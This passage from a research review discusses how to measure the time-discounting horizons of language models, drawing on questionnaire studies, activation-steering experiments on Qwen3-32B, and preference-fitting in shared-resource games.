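Other ways of asking give very different horizons. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a 27-item questionnaire designed for people. The fitted curves were hyperbolic, and the models discounted three to eight times less steeply than a human comparison group. On those curves, money loses half its value after about 77 days for people and after 8 to 20 months for the models. At GPT-5's rate of 4.9% a year, halving would take 14 years. The two studies tested different sets of models, but such a large difference suggests that the questions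 also affect the answer.

For some models, a single discount rate is meaningless. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the six-month option could meet. About half the time, the model chose the ten-year option, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. The best commercial models chose correctly in 95–100% of cases. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports that most of the models tested did not trade off delay against extra money in an orderly way. A tester should therefore check that a model's choices are consistent before converting them into a horizon.

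According to *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums delayed by up to five years fit a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one poorly. A mixture of value components with different horizons could produce a hyperbolic curve. A single component that allows for an unknown risk could also produce one, as could training on text by people who discount hyperbolically, so the curve alone can't show how many value components a model has.

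### Looking for a horizon inside the network

Changing a model's internal activity can show whether some part of that activity controls how the model treats delay. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) recorded the activity of Qwen3-32B on pairs of short-term and long-term answers to the same questions. They averaged the differences within the pairs to get a direction in the model's activity, then added or subtracted that direction while the model answered new questions about money.

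Without intervention, a delayed sum had to be 2.67 times as large as a sooner one before the model would wait for it, averaged over delays from one hour to ten years. Pushing the model toward the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and pushing it toward the long term lowered it to 1.12. At a delay of ten years, the required sums under the two interventions differed by a factor of more than 56. Pushing the model in random directions with the same strength had smaller and less consistent effects.

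The direction came from questions about plans and priorities, yet it changed choices about money, so it seems to affect time preference in general. Mráz and Shenk caution that the direction may also encode related ideas such as urgency or abstraction. The experiment doesn't show whether the model has separate horizons for money, safety and other outcomes. To find out, researchers could apply the same intervention while the model chooses between earlier and later outcomes of each kind. If the horizons are separate, the intervention might lengthen some much more than others.

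### Measuring the horizon of a single learned drive

Nobody appears to have measured the horizon of a single learned drive, such as one of the competing values that shard theory describes, in a network without separate value heads. The closest work is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026). It jointly estimates how much weight language models give to their own payoff, their partner's payoff, the inequality between the two and the effect on the environment, based on the models' choices in three games about shared resources.

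Abels and colleagues fit these weights jointly with a discount factor, a probability of looking only one round ahead, and terms for random choices and for repeating the previous action. A model that contributes little to a common fund may give little weight to others, discount later benefits or fail to plan for them. Because the parameters are fitted jointly, the estimated weights reflect this uncertainty. The researchers also vary the number of rounds and the size of the environmental stakes across 500 scenarios per game, which helps to separate these explanations.

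They also compared the games with 15 tests of social and environmental preferences, ten established and five new. The preferences estimated from these tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, while a model of behaviour fitted to one game partly predicted behaviour in the others. Answers to simple questions about money may be equally poor predictors of how far ahead a model looks when its goals conflict.

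The method uses one discount factor for all four concerns, so it can't show whether a model discounts future effects on the environment less than its own future payoff. Giving each concern its own discount factor would require a modest change to the equations. The researchers could then compare this version with the original, which fits a single γ, on games not used to fit either one. The walking experiment lacked this comparison.

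The games would also have to be longer. They last at most five rounds, so the latest reward arrives four rounds after the first decision. With that delay, a reward keeps 66% of its value at γ = 0.9, 96% at 0.99 and 99.6% at 0.999. Five rounds could be enough to distinguish a horizon of 10 rounds from one of 100, but probably not one of 100 from one of 1,000.
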